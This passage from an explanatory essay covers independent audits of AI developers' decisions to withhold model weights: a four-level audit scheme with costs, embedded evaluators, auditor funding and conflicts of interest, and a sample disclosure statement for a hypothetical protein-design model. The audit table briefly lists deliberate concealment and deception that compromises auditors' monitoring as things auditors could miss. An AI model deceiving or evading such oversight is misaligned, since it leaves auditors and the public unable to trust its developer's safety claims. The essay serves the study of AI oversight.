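A developer can give independent reviewers its full reasons and evidence for withholding the weights, and let them publish only a verdict. Readers learn whether informed outsiders agree with the decision, while the evidence stays secret. This fails if the reviewers see too little or depend on the developer's goodwill.

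Brundage and colleagues wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* for AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent audits of AI companies. They define such an audit as a rigorous check, by outsiders with deep and secure access to private information, of a company's claims about safety and security. The auditors would also compare the company's practices with relevant standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

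| Level | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | The model through an API for a few weeks or more, with some safeguards switched off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Safety documents, records of decisions, samples of training logs and staff interviews, over several months | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
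| 3, high | Every model, process and decision, over several years | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, they thought companies could already manage the first level and could reach the second within months if they invested in it. They thought the third and fourth still needed research.

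In a level 1 audit, auditors could test whether the model has the ability that worries its developer, and compare it with models anyone can download. To find out whether safety or revenue drove the decision to withhold the weights, they would need the records and interviews that come with level 2. They could publish an answer to either question without describing any dangerous results.

Brundage and colleagues want each report to state what the auditors examined, what they could not examine and why, their level of assurance, their reasoning and any reservations. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it. A conclusion should also lapse when its assumptions stop being true, for instance when another developer publishes an equally capable model.

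The proposal fits biology less well because it covers general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models can also be dangerous and suggest that others could adapt the scheme. Most university laboratories could not pay $300,000 for an audit, so they would need a cheaper version or outside funding.

### What outsiders can see today

In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access any customer has. Some companies' system cards mentioned evaluators without naming them, so readers could not ask the evaluators how they had done the tests. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations doing this work employed only a few hundred people full time.

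Some outsiders saw more in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff under a contract. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. This access resembles level 2, and METR published its conclusion without the confidential data. But METR studied how fast Anthropic was developing AI and did not judge a decision to withhold a model.

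Government institutes can sometimes see more than private evaluators, and a few companies have let them read models' step-by-step reasoning and internal documents. According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most governments do, though still a limited amount. For example, its test of Mythos Preview on a simulated network gave the public independent evidence about a model they could not use. The US government can test unreleased models under the June order, but it doesn't have to publish the results.

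Amodei wants companies to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees. They could watch a company decide whether to release a model, whereas a later auditor has to reconstruct the decision from records. They might notice, for instance, that managers discussed revenue for an hour and safety for five minutes. But they need the full access that companies have promised them, and according to thezvi, they have not yet received it.

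Working beside a company's staff every day may also make evaluators less willing to criticise them. Auditors in other industries limit this risk with cooling-off periods before people move between auditor and client. For embedded evaluators, the right to publish a disagreement without the company's approval may matter more, because the public would otherwise hear only from evaluators who agreed with the company.

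### Who pays the reviewers, and who chooses them?

Evaluators of AI companies get most of their money from charitable grants and from the companies themselves. A developer usually chooses its evaluators, decides what they see and can influence what they publish. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because it might lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they check can end up approving those companies without real scrutiny, and say this happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

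They propose that payment never depend on the result, that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, and that everyone disclose their financial ties. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. Other industries often set that limit at 10% or 15%, but it might be hard to meet with so few leading AI companies. Trump and colleagues similarly want published conflict-of-interest rules for anyone who evaluates a biological model during an embargo window, and would include qualified institutions outside the developer's home country among the evaluators.

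A developer could still choose a friendly auditor. Brundage and colleagues therefore want researchers to study other ways to pay auditors, such as payments from insurers or large customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if audits became common.

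They think insurers deserve particular attention because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. That incentive would help catch careless releases, but it is less likely to catch unnecessary secrecy, since an insurer rarely pays a claim because a scientist could not download a model. A levy or public fund may be better for decisions to withhold weights, particularly if scientists and defenders who need such models help choose the reviewers. A small laboratory's funder could choose and pay reviewers directly.

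### A specimen statement

Suppose a small company has built a protein-design model called Heron-1. The left column of this table contains the company's full statement of reasons for withholding the weights, and the right column explains what each sentence reveals.

| Statement | What it gives away |
|---|---|
| We are withholding the weights of Heron-1, our protein-design model, but anyone can use it on our website, where we block requests involving toxins. | Little, since any user of the website would discover the block. |
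| In our tests, Heron-1 redesigned known toxins so that software for screening DNA orders often missed them. | The type of weakness, which Microsoft's study had already made public. The toxins, the software and the method stay secret. |
| We had decided beforehand to withhold the weights if more than 10% of designs escaped; more did, and the best downloadable model stayed below 10%. | That Heron-1 is worth stealing, and that existing downloads are less useful to an attacker. The exact rate stays secret. |
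| Nobody has made these proteins, so we do not know whether they would be harmful. | That an attacker would still face uncertain laboratory work. |
| Our funder chose and paid two outside reviewers, who repeated the tests; one supported our decision, and the other preferred downloads for registered users. | Nothing useful to an attacker. Readers learn that the decision was a close one. |
| Companies that cannot send us confidential designs lose most, and they can use older open models. | Which customers a rival might try to win. |
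| We expect someone to publish an equivalent model within a year. | That a patient attacker could wait, as most would already assume. |
| We will review the decision by June 1, 2027, or sooner if the screening companies we have briefed finish updating their software. | That the weakness remains for now, and roughly how long it might last. |
| We also earn money from the website, but we would publish the weights if the danger were gone. | The company's commercial interest, and a promise that critics can quote later. |
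| We have published a separate hash for each part of our test report, and after the review we will release every part except the designs and methods. | Nothing before the release, if each hash includes a random value. |

The sentences about screening are the riskiest to publish. If Heron-1 had exposed a weakness nobody had described before, the company should have told the screening companies first and published only the category of danger and a date for the full statement.

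Outsiders could test several of these claims without the weights. A DNA company could say whether anyone had briefed it. Qualified scientists could measure how often designs from the best downloadable model escape screening. By June 1, 2027, the public could see whether the developer had carried out its review, and a few months later it could see whether anyone had published an equivalent model.
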